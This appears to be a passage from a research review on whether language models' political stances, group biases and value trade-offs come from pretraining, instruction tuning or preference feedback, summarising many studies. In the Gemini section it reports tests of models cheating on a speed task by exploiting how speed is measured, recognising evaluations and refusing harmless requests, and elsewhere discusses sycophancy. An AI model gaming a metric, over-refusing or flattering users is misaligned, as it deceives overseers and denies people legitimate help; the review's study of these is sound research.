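A direct test is to swap instruction data between base models. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, did this for 32 cognitive biases, such as the framing effect, in which a treatment with a 90% survival rate looks better than one with a 10% mortality rate. They fine-tuned OLMo-7B and Google's T5-11B on both their own and each other's instruction data, with three random seeds for each combination. If the base model determines the biases, models with the same base should resemble each other more than models with the same instruction data do, and the reverse should hold if instruction data determines them.

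The models grouped more closely by base model than by instruction data. The silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and is higher when models are closer to their own group than to the other one, was 0.104 for grouping by base model, 0.028 for grouping by instruction data and 0.014 for random grouping. Even the highest of these is low, so the groups overlap a good deal. In a finer comparison that used the scores for individual scenarios, the gap narrowed, with 0.066 for base model and 0.034 for instruction data, and the grouping by instruction data became statistically significant too. The main pattern reappeared in versions of Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B that other people had fully fine-tuned.

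This is better evidence than a correlation, because the researchers decided which base model received which data. But they did not vary the pretraining text alone, since OLMo and T5 also have different architectures. The base models' scores also complicate the conclusion. On one test of whether beliefs distort logical judgement, OLMo scored 0.00 before fine-tuning and 0.53 after. Itzhak and colleagues suppose that pretraining leaves a *latent bias*, which fine-tuning brings out. If so, the bias depends on both stages, and removing either might prevent it.

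The study of sycophancy that described Qwen's training data found something similar. Base models almost never followed cues such as a user's suggested answer. Their internal activations contained a weak trace of the tendency to do so, which alignment tuning made three to five times stronger and turned into a direction that controls the answers. Whether pretraining or tuning caused the sycophancy depends on whether the trace already counts as sycophancy.

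*Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (2025) tracked how models changed during preference optimisation. The researchers asked models what someone would tell a friend about, for example, a disappointing cake, and used the answers to estimate how much weight each model gives to being informative and to being kind. They did eight training runs, one for each combination of two starting models (from the Qwen and Llama families), two feedback datasets and two algorithms (PPO and DPO). The largest changes came in the first quarter of training. The feedback moved both models in the expected directions, but they did not converge on the same balance between the two values. These runs also began with instruction-tuned models, so some of the lasting difference may come from the companies' own post-training.

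### Political content at each stage

All this evidence concerns differences between model families, but the puzzle about lives is partly about a similarity, because GPT-5, Gemini and DeepSeek gave similar rankings. If pretraining explains that similarity, the companies' texts must lean the same way. Ceron and colleagues checked whether open corpora do so on politics. They sampled documents from the training data of Olmo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia, three model families chosen because their pretraining corpora do not overlap. They left out code and mathematics, and had two language models label each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral.

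| Training data | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3, main pretraining | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Olmo 3, second pretraining round | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| Falcon 2, pretraining | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| Pythia, pretraining | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| Olmo 3, instruction data | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
| Olmo 3, preference data for DPO | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

Left-leaning documents outnumber right-leaning ones in both the pretraining and post-training data. The true ratios may be higher, because in a test on news articles the labelling procedure found only 59% of the left-leaning pieces but 75% of the right-leaning ones. Pretraining contains far more political text, in total and as a share of documents, but the political text in post-training is more one-sided. Whether the table supports pretraining or post-training as the source therefore depends on whether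 quantity or one-sidedness matters more.

Ceron and colleagues then compared the texts with the models' opinions. For each of eight policy issues, including migration, welfare and environmental protection, they counted the documents in support (S) and in opposition (O) and computed a stance:

stance = (S − O) / (S + O)

A stance of 1 means every document with a position supports the policy, and −1 means every one opposes it. To get a comparable figure for the models, the researchers collected 2,160 responses to each of 239 statements from European voting-advice websites, using many wordings.

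The models' stances correlated with those in their training data at 0.88 on average. For the Olmo 3 base model, the correlation was 0.92 with the main pretraining corpus and 0.91 with the second pretraining corpus. The correlation was 0.96 between the instruction data and the model tuned on them, and 0.93 between the preference data and the model tuned on those. Only Pythia's correlation, 0.66, was not statistically significant, because that model gave many invalid answers.

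Ceron and colleagues say that these correlations are associative, not causal. The main difficulty in inferring a cause is that the stances in all the corpora are nearly the same. The correlation between the stances of different pretraining corpora averages 0.96, and it is 0.997 between Falcon's corpus and Pythia's. Falcon's opinions would therefore match Pythia's training data about as well as its own.

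A correlation between a model's opinions and its pretraining corpus also doesn't show which training stage the opinions came from, because the data in each stage can express similar stances. Ceron and colleagues also published document counts for the older Olmo 2 data. Based on those counts, the stances in the main pretraining corpus correlate at 0.93 with those in the instruction data and at 0.99 with those in the preference data. A model that took its political opinions entirely from the instruction data would still have opinions that correlate at 0.93 with the pretraining corpus, about as strongly as the Olmo 3 base model's opinions correlate with its own pretraining corpus.

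Statisticians call this problem *collinearity*, and regression doesn't solve it. Suppose a model's stance m on each issue is a weighted sum of the pretraining stance p and the instruction-data stance s:

m = w_p · p + w_s · s + error

The correlation between p and s is 0.93, which makes the uncertainty about each weight 1/√(1 − 0.93²), or about 2.7, times what it would be if the two were uncorrelated. When preference data replaces instruction data in the comparison, the factor is more than six. With only eight issues to fit, almost any division of weight between the stages would be consistent with the results.

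The Olmo 3 base model's stances already matched the pretraining text before any training on instruction data, so the instruction data cannot have produced the match. This is the study's strongest evidence for the pretraining view, although base models often give weak or inconsistent answers. The stages also aren't perfectly separate. The pretraining mix of Olmo 2, for instance, included Flan, the collection of instruction tasks that Itzhak and colleagues used for fine-tuning.

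Ceron and colleagues also argue that the correlation between data and opinions rises only slightly, from 0.91 in the base model to 0.96 after instruction tuning, which suggests that pretraining had already established the alignment. But a correlation does not depend on scale, so it would stay the same if instruction tuning doubled the strength of every opinion. That strength matters a great deal for an exchange rate between lives, because the rate grows exponentially with the utility gap.

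Migration is the issue closest to the treatment of nationalities. In the Olmo 2 data, 59% of the pretraining documents that took a position opposed restrictive migration policy, compared with 84% in the instruction data, though the second figure rests on only 104 documents. A model that learned its stance from the instruction data would have a much firmer view in the same direction. It is an open question whether opposition to migration limits would make a model value foreign lives more highly.

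### Gender and occupation in the first Olmo model

An earlier paper, *How Far Can Bias Go?* (Thaler, Köksal and colleagues, 2024), examined a trait on which the training stages did differ, the link between gender and occupation. It traced this link from Dolma, the pretraining corpus of the first Olmo model, to the model's own writing. For each of 220 occupations, the researchers sampled 100,000 documents and counted male and female words in the sentences that named the occupation. Only 28 occupations appeared more often with female words than with male ones. The researchers then had three versions of the model write more than 3 million texts about people in these jobs.

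The base model followed the corpus closely and slightly exaggerated it. On average, its share of texts about women was 8.5 percentage points below Dolma's. The share rose to 10.5 points above Dolma's after instruction tuning and 27.1 points above after preference optimisation. Someone who had studied only the corpus and the base model would have predicted the wrong direction for the final model.

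Part of the original pattern remained. The tuned models wrote about women more often in most occupations, but the increase was smallest in manual trades such as construction and repair. Post-training changed how often the models wrote about women overall much more than it changed the contrast between men's and women's jobs. It could affect nationalities similarly, raising or lowering the value the models assign to a whole set of countries while keeping much of the order within the set that pretraining produced.

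Word counts in the later data don't explain the reversal. The instruction data contained 61% male words, and the preferred answers in the preference data also leaned male. A model that copied these frequencies would have stayed male-leaning, yet the final version over-represented women in most occupations. Thaler and colleagues point out that the rejected answers leaned male more strongly (an average imbalance of 20.4%) than the preferred ones (12.8%). Preference optimisation trains a model on the difference between the two sets, so it could push the model further towards women than either set.

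The prompts also differed between the base and tuned models. The base model completed openings such as "The plumber works", while the tuned models answered requests to describe a person in the job. Some of the 27 points may come from this difference, since a request to describe a person could lead a model to write about women more often than an unfinished sentence does.

### Adding text to pretraining

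Researchers can avoid collinearity by changing the text and keeping everything else the same. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, came close to this with Llama 2 13B, an open model from Meta. They continued pretraining separate copies of the model on three sets of Chinese-language documents, then applied standard post-training in English. The first set contained news articles scripted by the Chinese government, the second contained other state-controlled news with the same spread of topics and dates, and the third was a random sample of Chinese web text.

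After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model's answers in Chinese were more favourable to China's government than the original model's nearly 80% of the time. The other two sets had a weaker effect in the same direction. The scripted and unscripted news covered similar events, so the difference in their effects comes from what the articles said about those events and how they said it. The effect also persisted after a round of post-training, but the example answers used in that round were in English and would have done little to change how the model evaluated Chinese institutions.

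The same study shows that a source can make up a small share of a corpus but a much larger share of the text on a narrow subject. In a large open corpus, 1.64% of the Chinese documents overlapped with state-scripted or state-curated text. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from about 3% to 24%, depending on the keyword. Direct comparisons between the lives of different nationalities are also a narrow subject. If most of these comparisons came from charity appeals, the appeals could shape a model's choices even though they make up a negligible part of the web.

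Nobody appears to have run the equivalent experiment for lives. It would involve adding either a few thousand charity appeals or an equal number of neutral articles about the same countries, applying identical post-training, and measuring the intercepts and slopes for each country. The Llama 2 result suggests that adding such texts could have an effect. It also weakens the argument from volume, because the 6,400 articles were a tiny fraction of the model's training text. They changed its answers because they were concentrated on one subject and came late in training, and instruction data come even later.

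## The view that instruction data is the source

Instruction data show a model what its answers should look like. According to this view, the example answers determine which of the opinions in the pretraining text the assistant expresses, and preference optimisation then changes its style more than its opinions. How one-sided the examples are would therefore matter more than how many there are. In Olmo 3's instruction data, left-leaning documents outnumber right-leaning ones by about six to one.

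The SFT objective gives the view some support. Suppose the example answers to a question take stance A a fraction q of the time, and the model takes it with probability p. The average loss is

−q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p)

The supervised fine-tuning (SFT) loss is lowest when p, the model's probability of giving an answer, equals q, that answer's share of the examples, whatever p was before training. If SFT runs to completion, it therefore replaces the model's old leaning with the proportions in the examples, whereas preference optimisation only adds to the old log-odds. SFT replaces the leaning only on questions that the examples cover. Few examples are about whose life to save, so the view also depends on attitudes spreading from other questions to this one.

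### Stances after instruction tuning

The most detailed test of this view is *Value Drifts* (2025), in which Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues measured models' stances repeatedly during post-training. They began with base models of 3 to 8 billion parameters from the Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families. From a collection of prompts by people in 75 countries, they drew 50 questions on each of 11 topics, including abortion, immigration, the death penalty and racism. GPT-4o classified each answer as supportive of the topic, opposed to it or neutral. Gemini 2.5 Pro also classified 25,000 of the answers, and its labels matched GPT-4o's on 93% of them.

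The researchers averaged these judgements into a probability P(s) for each stance s on each topic. *Drift magnitude* is the change in that probability over a stage of training:

M(s) = P_end(s) − P_start(s)

If the share of neutral answers rises by 0.38, the combined share of the other two stances must fall by 0.38. *Drift time* is the fraction of the training run completed when the change happens, so a low value means the change came early.

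Bhatia and colleagues fine-tuned the models on one of two general-purpose datasets. WildChat contains real conversations between users and GPT-3.5, and Alpaca contains instructions and answers that an older OpenAI model generated from 175 human-written examples. Of the examples that touched on the 11 topics, 72.3% in WildChat were neutral and 67% in Alpaca were supportive. On immigration, fine-tuning Llama-3-3B on WildChat raised its share of neutral answers by 0.38. Fine-tuning it on Alpaca raised that share by only 0.01 and the share of supportive answers by 0.15.

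The base model and the questions were the same in both cases, so the instruction data caused the difference. Nobody designed either dataset to teach views on immigration. But the datasets also differ in size, with about 256,000 training examples from WildChat and 47,000 from Alpaca. Of the 500 neutral WildChat examples the researchers examined, 62% were refusals and 38% were balanced discussions. GPT-3.5 had presumably learned to refuse in its own post-training, which included preference feedback. So WildChat is the immediate source of the new model's neutrality, but the original source may be the preference data used to train GPT-3.5.

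### The value gap in ordinary preference data

The researchers next applied PPO, DPO and SimPO, a variant of DPO, to the fine-tuned models. They used two popular preference datasets, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, with about 61,000 pairs each. The stances from SFT hardly changed, and the small changes came early. DPO moved the stances slightly more than the other two methods did.

Bhatia and colleagues attribute this stability to a small *value gap*, meaning that the chosen and rejected answers in a pair usually take similar stances. They estimated how likely each answer was to be supportive, neutral or opposed, and measured the Euclidean distance between the two sets of probabilities, which was very small for most pairs. The answers differed mainly in length, tone and style, so the pairs contained little information about which stance to prefer.

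The explanation is plausible, but these distances don't show which stance the chosen answers favour. Large gaps would cancel out if they were split evenly between support and opposition, so small gaps that all favoured one side could push a model further. A researcher needs the average signed difference between chosen and rejected answers to know whether a dataset pushes a model towards one stance.

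### Preference data with a large value gap

The researchers built preference data with a large value gap to test whether the data or the algorithms had kept the stances stable. They collected 9,453 prompts on the 11 topics from the two preference datasets and had Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct write a supportive and an opposing answer to each. They labeled the supportive answer as chosen in one version of the data and the opposing answer as chosen in the other.

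On immigration, training Llama-3-3B towards support raised its supportive answers by 0.53 with DPO, by 0.15 with SimPO and not at all with PPO. The averages over all 11 topics, calculated from the published results for each topic, are less tidy:

| Starting model | Method | Change in support, when trained towards support | Change in opposition, when trained towards opposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-3B after WildChat | PPO | 0.00 | +0.05 |
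| | DPO | +0.42 | +0.49 |
| | SimPO | +0.17 | +0.01 |
| Qwen3-4B after WildChat | PPO | −0.02 | +0.01 |
| | DPO | +0.44 | +0.23 |
| | SimPO | +0.15 | 0.00 |
| After Alpaca | PPO | +0.05 | +0.36 |
| | DPO | +0.11 | +0.27 |
| | SimPO | +0.02 | +0.02 |

It is unclear which model the last three rows describe, because the published drift magnitudes for the Alpaca-trained Llama and Qwen models are identical in every cell, which looks like a copying error. Whichever model it is, PPO moved it further towards opposition than DPO did. The conclusion that PPO preserves the stances from SFT therefore holds for the models trained on WildChat but not in general.

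Bhatia and colleagues attribute PPO's small effect to its penalty for moving away from the starting model, and weakening that penalty did allow somewhat larger drifts. But the penalty can't be the whole explanation, because PPO and DPO have the same ideal solution. PPO also learns from answers the model writes itself, while DPO learns from answers in a dataset, so if a model almost never opposes immigration, PPO has almost no opposing answers to reward.

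This would also explain the Alpaca result. When DPO trained the Alpaca model towards support, its opposing answers fell by 0.14 on average, so they must have started at 0.14 or higher. In the WildChat-trained Llama they fell by only 0.01. PPO may therefore have had more opposing answers to reinforce in the Alpaca model. If so, instruction data also limit what later feedback can change.

DPO compares the model with its own starting point. Let Δ be the log-probability of the chosen answer minus that of the rejected one. The loss for a pair is

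−log σ( β · (Δ_now − Δ_start) )

where σ is the logistic function. This loss falls whenever the gap moves towards the chosen answer, even if that answer remains the less likely of the two. Bhatia and colleagues conclude that DPO strengthens a stance the model already favours and moves it only partway towards one it doesn't. In the table, this is true of Qwen3-4B but not of Llama-3-3B, which moved slightly further towards opposition.

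Partial movement does not require a special anchoring effect, since the same change in log-odds shifts the probability of a rare answer less than that of a common one. Adding 2 to the log-odds raises a stance's probability from 50% to 88%, but from 5% to only 28%.

SimPO removes the starting model from the loss. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, replaced the log-probability of an answer with its average per token, a, and required the chosen answer to lead by a margin γ:

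−log σ( β · (a_chosen − a_rejected) − γ )

Bhatia and colleagues attribute the small movement in stances under SimPO to a training signal that fades once the model reaches the margin γ. But the signal from a logistic loss fades gradually and does not stop at γ, and drift stayed much the same when they varied γ. Meng and colleagues give other reasons why SimPO tends to stay close to the starting model, including a small learning rate. *Value Drifts* used a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ for SimPO and PPO but 1 × 10⁻⁵ for DPO, twenty times higher. Each setting followed common practice for its method, but the comparison can't show how much of DPO's larger effect comes from its objective rather than its higher learning rate.

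Ordinary preference data did not change these stances, but deliberately slanted data could change them by half the scale or more. The experiment therefore does not show that preference optimisation in general leaves values unchanged.

### Removing a learned preference

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) later controlled the slant of the instruction data directly in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* They used American survey questions on which the majority answers of two groups differ, with groups defined by party, education or religion. They trained three base models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on mixtures with 0% to 100% of one group's answers, in steps of 10 points. Among the model's answers that matched either group's majority, they measured the share that matched one group's. This share measures whose opinions a model expresses, which is different from how much it values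 the people who hold them.

When one party's answers made up somewhat more than half of the training examples, the trained model agreed with that party even more often than the party's share of the examples. The leaning also spread, more weakly, to survey questions that the training data did not cover, and it stopped growing once one side had more than about 70% of the examples. Training on answers about poverty or immigration can affect a model's choices between lives only if leanings spread in this way. However, the questions left out of training came from the same surveys and divided the same two groups.

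Liu and colleagues then tried to undo the effects of SFT. They made eleven versions of Llama-3.1-8B whose agreement with Democrats rather than Republicans ranged from 0.00 to 0.99. A second round of SFT could bring every version back to an even split, using a mixture in which each party's answers made up between 40% and 60%. DPO on a balanced mixture left each version close to where it had started, and bringing the most extreme versions to an even split took a clear majority of opposing answers. This is consistent with the mathematics of the two objectives, since balanced preference pairs in DPO add nothing to the old log-odds.

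The same study helps answer the objection that instruction data hardly ever mention the groups in question. The researchers had slanted versions of Llama-3.1-8B answer 5,000 questions from a benchmark of common-sense reasoning, general knowledge or school mathematics, and fine-tuned smaller models on the answers. None of the questions asked for an opinion, but the smaller models' opinions still shifted towards those of the model whose answers they were trained on. This happened with all three benchmarks and with smaller models from the Llama, Qwen and OLMo families.

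An unequal valuation could therefore pass from one company's model to another's through examples of homework help, and searching the instruction data for sentences about Nigerians or Americans could miss the examples that caused it.

### Gemini with and without later training

Academic experiments use small models and short training recipes, but Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* (2026) tested production models. The company's interpretability team fine-tuned the pretraining-only versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash on Gemini's own SFT mixture. It then compared them with the released models, which had also gone through reinforcement learning and other later training stages.

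The SFT-only models behaved much like the released ones. The tests covered:

- how often a model makes the wrong decision in an alignment dilemma, and how often it recognises that it is being tested
- how often it refuses harmless requests that look harmful, and how often it answers harmful ones
- how often it cheats when asked to speed up a program, for instance by exploiting the way its speed is measured
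- how often various behaviours appear in its responses to 50,000 anonymised prompts from real users

The team had not expected this result and now regards SFT as a promising stage for changing Gemini's behaviour. However, Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* reports that removing undesirable examples from the SFT data often works poorly.

Google DeepMind does not extend the finding to other model families and warns that it may not hold for future versions of Gemini. The team also expects many of the behaviours that its automatic raters flagged in user prompts to be false positives. None of the tests compared nationalities, races or sexes.

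The title is also stronger than the evidence, since the post attributes the properties to pretraining and SFT together. One reader asked how the pretraining-only models score, a comparison that would separate the two. Another suggested that Gemini's later safety training may be weak. In that case the similarity would reflect how one company trains its models and show little about what reinforcement learning can do. The experiment does show that the later stages were not needed to produce these behaviours, which is evidence against preference feedback as their source in Gemini.

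### From policies to groups

The topics in *Value Drifts* are mostly policies and moral questions. Racism is the closest to a valuation of groups, but the results on it do not show how SFT or DPO changes the treatment of racial groups. When DPO trained the WildChat version of Llama-3-3B to prefer answers opposing racism, opposing answers rose by 0.15, but answers labelled as supporting racism rose by 0.18. GPT-4o may have mislabelled some answers, because an answer in favour of anti-racist measures could seem to "support" a topic called racism.

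Instruction data seem to have much less effect on stereotypes, which are closer to unequal valuations of groups. In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) evaluated more than 780 checkpoints from several model families. Their tests compare the probabilities of two sentences, such as "Italy is known for being full of lazy people" and the same sentence with "diligent" in place of "lazy". In the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, the preference for stereotyped sentences rose most sharply in the first 7% of pretraining and stayed about level overall through SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning.

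Yahia and colleagues also compared the internal activations of base models and the tuned models made from them. They added noise to the word for the group, which disrupted the stereotype, and then restored the original activations at one position at a time. Activations from the base model restored the tuned model's preference about as well as the tuned model's own did, so post-training had apparently kept the same internal representation. The strength of the preference changed a little, and not always in the same direction. For professions, it rose by 14% in OLMo 2 and 10% in Qwen2.5 but fell by 9% in Llama 3.2.

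These results don't contradict *Value Drifts*, because *Value Drifts* measures what the assistant says when asked for its view, whereas these results come from measuring which sentence the network gives a higher probability in ordinary text. SFT could teach a model to give neutral answers about immigration without changing its associations with Italians. The social-bias tests by Liu and colleagues are consistent with this separation, since the scores did not reliably follow the opinions they had trained into their models.

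A forced choice between lives has something in common with both. The model answers as the assistant, but it has seen few or no examples of such a question, so it may fall back on associations from pretraining. That would fit the result of Itzhak and colleagues, who swapped instruction data and found that the base model mattered more, since ordinary instruction data presumably contain few worked examples of the framing effect. *Value Drifts* included no such swap. It used two families of base models but did not vary the pretraining text, so it cannot measure how much of a stance was already present or how much the base model limits what SFT can teach.

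Whether later training preserves the stances from SFT also depends on the preference data. The first Olmo model's over-representation of women, for example, grew during preference optimisation. Sun, Conmy and Engels found in *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?* that safety-related values in a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model rose during SFT and fell during DPO.

*Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (Nguyen, 2026) reports a preference that SFT did not produce. Each prompt is an unfinished message in which a user promises to flip a coin and then request one of two tasks, for example a harmless one for heads and a harmful one for tails. The text stops just before the result, and many tuned models give more than even odds to the side that leads to the harmless task. Across 400 such prompts, balanced for task order and coin side, the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3.1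 Instruct model showed almost no such bias before or after SFT, and the bias appeared at DPO.

The preference never appeared in the parallel "Think" version of Olmo 3, which went through the same sequence of stages. The preference pairs for the Instruct model compare chat answers, while those for the Think model compare the work of a strong and a weak reasoner. Nguyen takes this as a sign that the content of the pairs matters more than the use of DPO itself, which fits the explanation based on the value gap. However, the test measures the preference during the user's turn, so SFT may already have taught the assistant to prefer harmless tasks in its own answers, with DPO only extending that preference to the model's predictions about the user.

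## The view that preference feedback is the source

Pretraining text and instruction data give a model examples to imitate. Preference annotation also includes answers to avoid, so it can teach a model that some ways of speaking about a group are unacceptable. Optimisation can then turn annotators' slight preferences into strong preferences in the model. In the first Olmo model, for instance, the over-representation of women grew by more than 16 percentage points during preference optimisation.

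The view also fits the direction of GPT-4o's ranking, which we would not expect from the volume of news coverage. Annotators who mark down contempt towards disadvantaged people would push a model to favour those groups, and companies that all want an inoffensive assistant could end up with models that rank groups similarly.

Preference feedback could lead a model to value groups unequally because of who the annotators are, the guidelines they follow, or the way a reward model generalises their choices. A developer would fix the first by recruiting different annotators, the second by rewriting the guidelines, and the third by correcting the reward model.

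### Who the annotators are

Suppose one group of annotators prefers answer A 55% of the time and everyone else is evenly split. A wins 51% of comparisons if the group supplies 20% of the judgements, and 54% if it supplies 80%. With β at 0.1, ideal preference optimisation would make a model that starts evenly split choose A 60% of the time in the first case and 83% in the second. The mix of annotators could therefore matter a good deal, even when the groups barely disagree. Outsiders can rarely check that mix. *Rejected Dialects* (2025), which examines how reward models treat African American Language, notes that little information is available about who annotates most reward datasets.

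In an early study, *Whose Preferences?*, Lerner, Ash and colleagues (2024) showed 1,000 annotators pairs of often toxic comments that were alike except for the group they mentioned. They asked whether it would be unfair for a moderator to delete only one comment in a pair. The odds of accepting unequal treatment were 0.79 times as high for annotators with a high-school education as for those with a bachelor's degree, and 0.81 times as high for political independents as for Democrats. Annotators' race and sex made no significant difference to their personal opinions.

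The researchers then trained classifiers on labels from different groups, where each label was an annotator's guess at what the average American would say. The classifiers differed in overall accuracy, but they weren't consistently better at predicting labels from the group they were trained on. The classifier trained on men's labels predicted women's labels about as well as the one trained on women's labels did (62.7% versus 62.0%).

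Lerner and colleagues also had data on a question closer to unequal valuation. Two of the four answer options let annotators say which comment was more justifiable to delete, and so which group they would protect more. But the researchers merged both with a third option into a single "not unfair" category, so their analysis doesn't show which group annotators favored.

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, trained language models on feedback from different groups. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, and each person rated five answers to prompts about gender. An uncensored 7-billion-parameter model wrote the answers, sometimes when instructed to respond as an empathetic person or as a believer in patriarchy. Participants rated toxicity, emotional awareness and three other qualities on a five-point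 scale.

The researchers formed equal-sized sets of ratings from women and men, from liberals and conservatives, and from White and Black participants. They turned the ratings into pairs of a higher-rated and a lower-rated answer and ran DPO separately on each set, using seven models of 1 to 14 billion parameters. GPT-4o-mini then scored the trained models' answers for toxicity, on a scale from 0 to 1, and for emotional awareness, as either 0 or 1.

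Pooled over the seven models, women's feedback produced toxicity scores 0.035 lower than men's. Liberal feedback raised emotional-awareness scores by 0.049 relative to conservative feedback, and White feedback raised them by 0.046 relative to Black feedback. All three differences were statistically significant.

Training on everyone's toxicity ratings lowered toxicity by 0.242 compared with the untrained models, about seven times the gap between training on women's feedback and training on men's. For emotional awareness, the differences between groups were larger relative to the overall effect of training, since training on everyone's ratings raised the score by only 0.083.

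Differences between annotator groups appeared only in the quality they had rated. Whether women or men gave the toxicity ratings had no significant effect on emotional awareness, and the source of the emotional-awareness ratings had no significant effect on toxicity. This is evidence against the idea that annotators' attitudes on one subject spread to distant ones, such as whose life to save. However, models trained only on toxicity ratings gained 0.068 in emotional awareness, nearly as much as models trained on ratings of emotional awareness. Training on one quality can therefore affect another, and the differences between groups may just have been too small to carry over detectably.

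The results on emotional awareness are also hard to interpret. Black and conservative participants rated the answers as more emotionally aware than White and liberal participants did, yet GPT-4o-mini gave lower scores to models trained on their feedback. A group that rated every answer one point higher would produce the same preference pairs, so generous rating alone can't explain this. The groups probably ranked the answers differently. If GPT-4o-mini's scores match the standards of White or liberal raters, feedback from those raters will seem to work better. Two human experts agreed with GPT-4o-mini about 85% of the time on a sample of 50 answers, which doesn't rule out such a bias.

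A rater's group did not predict individual ratings well. Women agreed with one another about toxicity at 0.38, and so did men, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The method of handling disagreement among raters affected toxicity more than their sex did. Keeping every rating lowered toxicity by 0.242, taking the majority vote by 0.158, and keeping only unanimous cases by 0.039, though the last also left fewer examples to train on.

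Ali and colleagues measured the tone of a model's answers, not how the model values the people who gave the feedback or the people in the prompts. Their experiment shows that the mix of annotators can change a model, which must be true for this view to hold, but it doesn't show that the mix produces unequal valuations.

Balanced recruitment may not produce balanced results either. *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy* (2026) reports an experiment that used different groups' survey opinions as preference data, with the same training budget for each group. The paper found that the models already matched Democrats' opinions better than Republicans' before training, and that DPO then improved the match more for Democrats, roughly doubling the gap. The match was better for Democrats with all four base models, so the effect of feedback depends partly on what the model learned earlier.

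### What the guidelines ask for

Annotation guidelines could create an asymmetry even if the annotators have no leaning. Suppose a company tells annotators to reject answers that demean marginalised groups and has no equivalent rule for other groups. Careful annotators would then penalise contempt for Nigerians more than the same contempt for Americans. An AI judge given the same instructions would do the same.

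The closest published experiment compares two sets of principles. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI method, a model judges answers by a list of principles called a constitution. For *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), researchers trained one model with Anthropic's standard constitution and another with one based on input from the American public. About 1,000 people took part, according to *AI Governance and Accountability* (2024), an outside analysis of Anthropic's practices, and the two constitutions shared roughly half of their concepts and values. The public constitution emphasised objectivity, impartiality and accessibility more. More than half of its principles encouraged good behaviour, while Anthropic's focused on discouraging bad behaviour.

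The model trained with the public constitution had lower bias scores on all nine social dimensions of BBQ, a test of stereotyping. One BBQ question describes a Christian and a Muslim fleeing a bombing and asks who probably planted the bomb, without giving enough information to tell. The improvement was especially clear for disability, which fits the public constitution's emphasis on accessibility.

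This makes it plausible that written principles affect how a model treats groups, but many principles differed at once, so nobody can tell which mattered. The lower bias could also have come from either of the two phases in which Constitutional AI uses the principles. Anthropic first trains the model to criticise and revise its own answers using them, which is closer to instruction tuning, and then uses AI feedback in reinforcement learning.

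No published study appears to isolate the effect of annotation guidelines on how a model values groups. To do so, researchers could ask the same annotators to judge the same answers under two sets of guidelines that differ in one rule about groups, and then train a model on each set of judgements.

The wording of the task might matter most where annotators have no firm opinion. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that people often answer questions about values without holding a view, or construct one on the spot from cues in the task. In two preference datasets, removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts and moved mean ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. The inconsistency was also biased in one direction, so collecting more judgements of the same kind would not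 average it away. A developer who traced a model's leaning to such annotations might find that it came from how the question was put rather than from a preference the annotators held.

### How the reward model generalises

A reward model can penalise a group that no annotator dislikes. Safety datasets contain many prompts meant to provoke racist answers, and annotators rightly reject those answers. Suppose an answer that mentions Black people wins 40% of the time against one that doesn't. A reward model that fits this pattern with a single penalty for the mention would set it at ln(0.4/0.6), or about −0.4. With β at 0.1, ideal optimisation would cut the odds of mentioning Black people by a factor of more than 50. This would happen even in harmless contexts, because the penalty applies to any mention, racist or not.

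Real reward models pick up accidental patterns of this kind. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) concludes that standard training magnifies subtle artefacts in preference data, although it examines general features of answers rather than the treatment of groups.

Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, found signs that reward models penalize some group names. They had ten open reward models score every token in their vocabularies as an answer to the same "greatest thing ever" question used in the comparison of Llama and Gemma. The Gemma-based models had about 256,000 tokens and the Llama-based ones about 128,000. In one Gemma-based model, "blacks" scored near the very bottom, close to "killers" and "massacres". In a Llama-based model from the same developer, "homosexuals" was among the lowest-scoring tokens, most of which were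 fragments of computer code.

The researchers compared the reward models with people using data from EloEverything, a website where volunteers choose which of two things they rank higher. The site had collected about 1.8 million choices from 12,515 users, covering more than 7,300 people, objects and concepts from Wikipedia. The researchers had the models score the same items as answers to a similar question. "Black people" ranked about 203rd in the human ranking and 6,591st on average in the models' rankings.

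Christian and colleagues suggest that names of minority groups appear disproportionately in unsafe or rejected training examples. Hate-speech filters have long had a similar fault, wrongly flagging harmless sentences that contain words such as "Muslim". The researchers also warn that their comparison with the website's users is limited, because those users are not a representative sample and a reward model's single score for an answer of a word or two leaves out the context. "Black people" could be an affectionate answer or a sarcastic one, and the two words alone don't show which. A low score may therefore be a precaution against offence, though it can still do harm if it leads the trained model to stop mentioning the group.

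Two other results fit the idea of a precaution. People ranked "human sexual activity" 45th, but the models ranked it 5,913th on average, so the penalty extends to sensitive subjects unrelated to minorities. And when the researchers searched one model for the lowest-scoring short answers, "Jews" appeared in the results for both the greatest thing ever and the worst thing ever. A model that valued Jews little should have scored the word low on the first question and high on the second. Low scores on both suggest a penalty on mentioning the group at all.

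Such a penalty does not explain the exchange rates. In forced choices between lives, models have tended to favour Black people over white people, while the reward models gave "Black people" a very low rank. A penalty on naming a group also would not apply directly, because the question already names both groups and the model answers with a letter. A better test would have a reward model score "A" and "B" as answers to the question about lives, which is possible with any open reward model.

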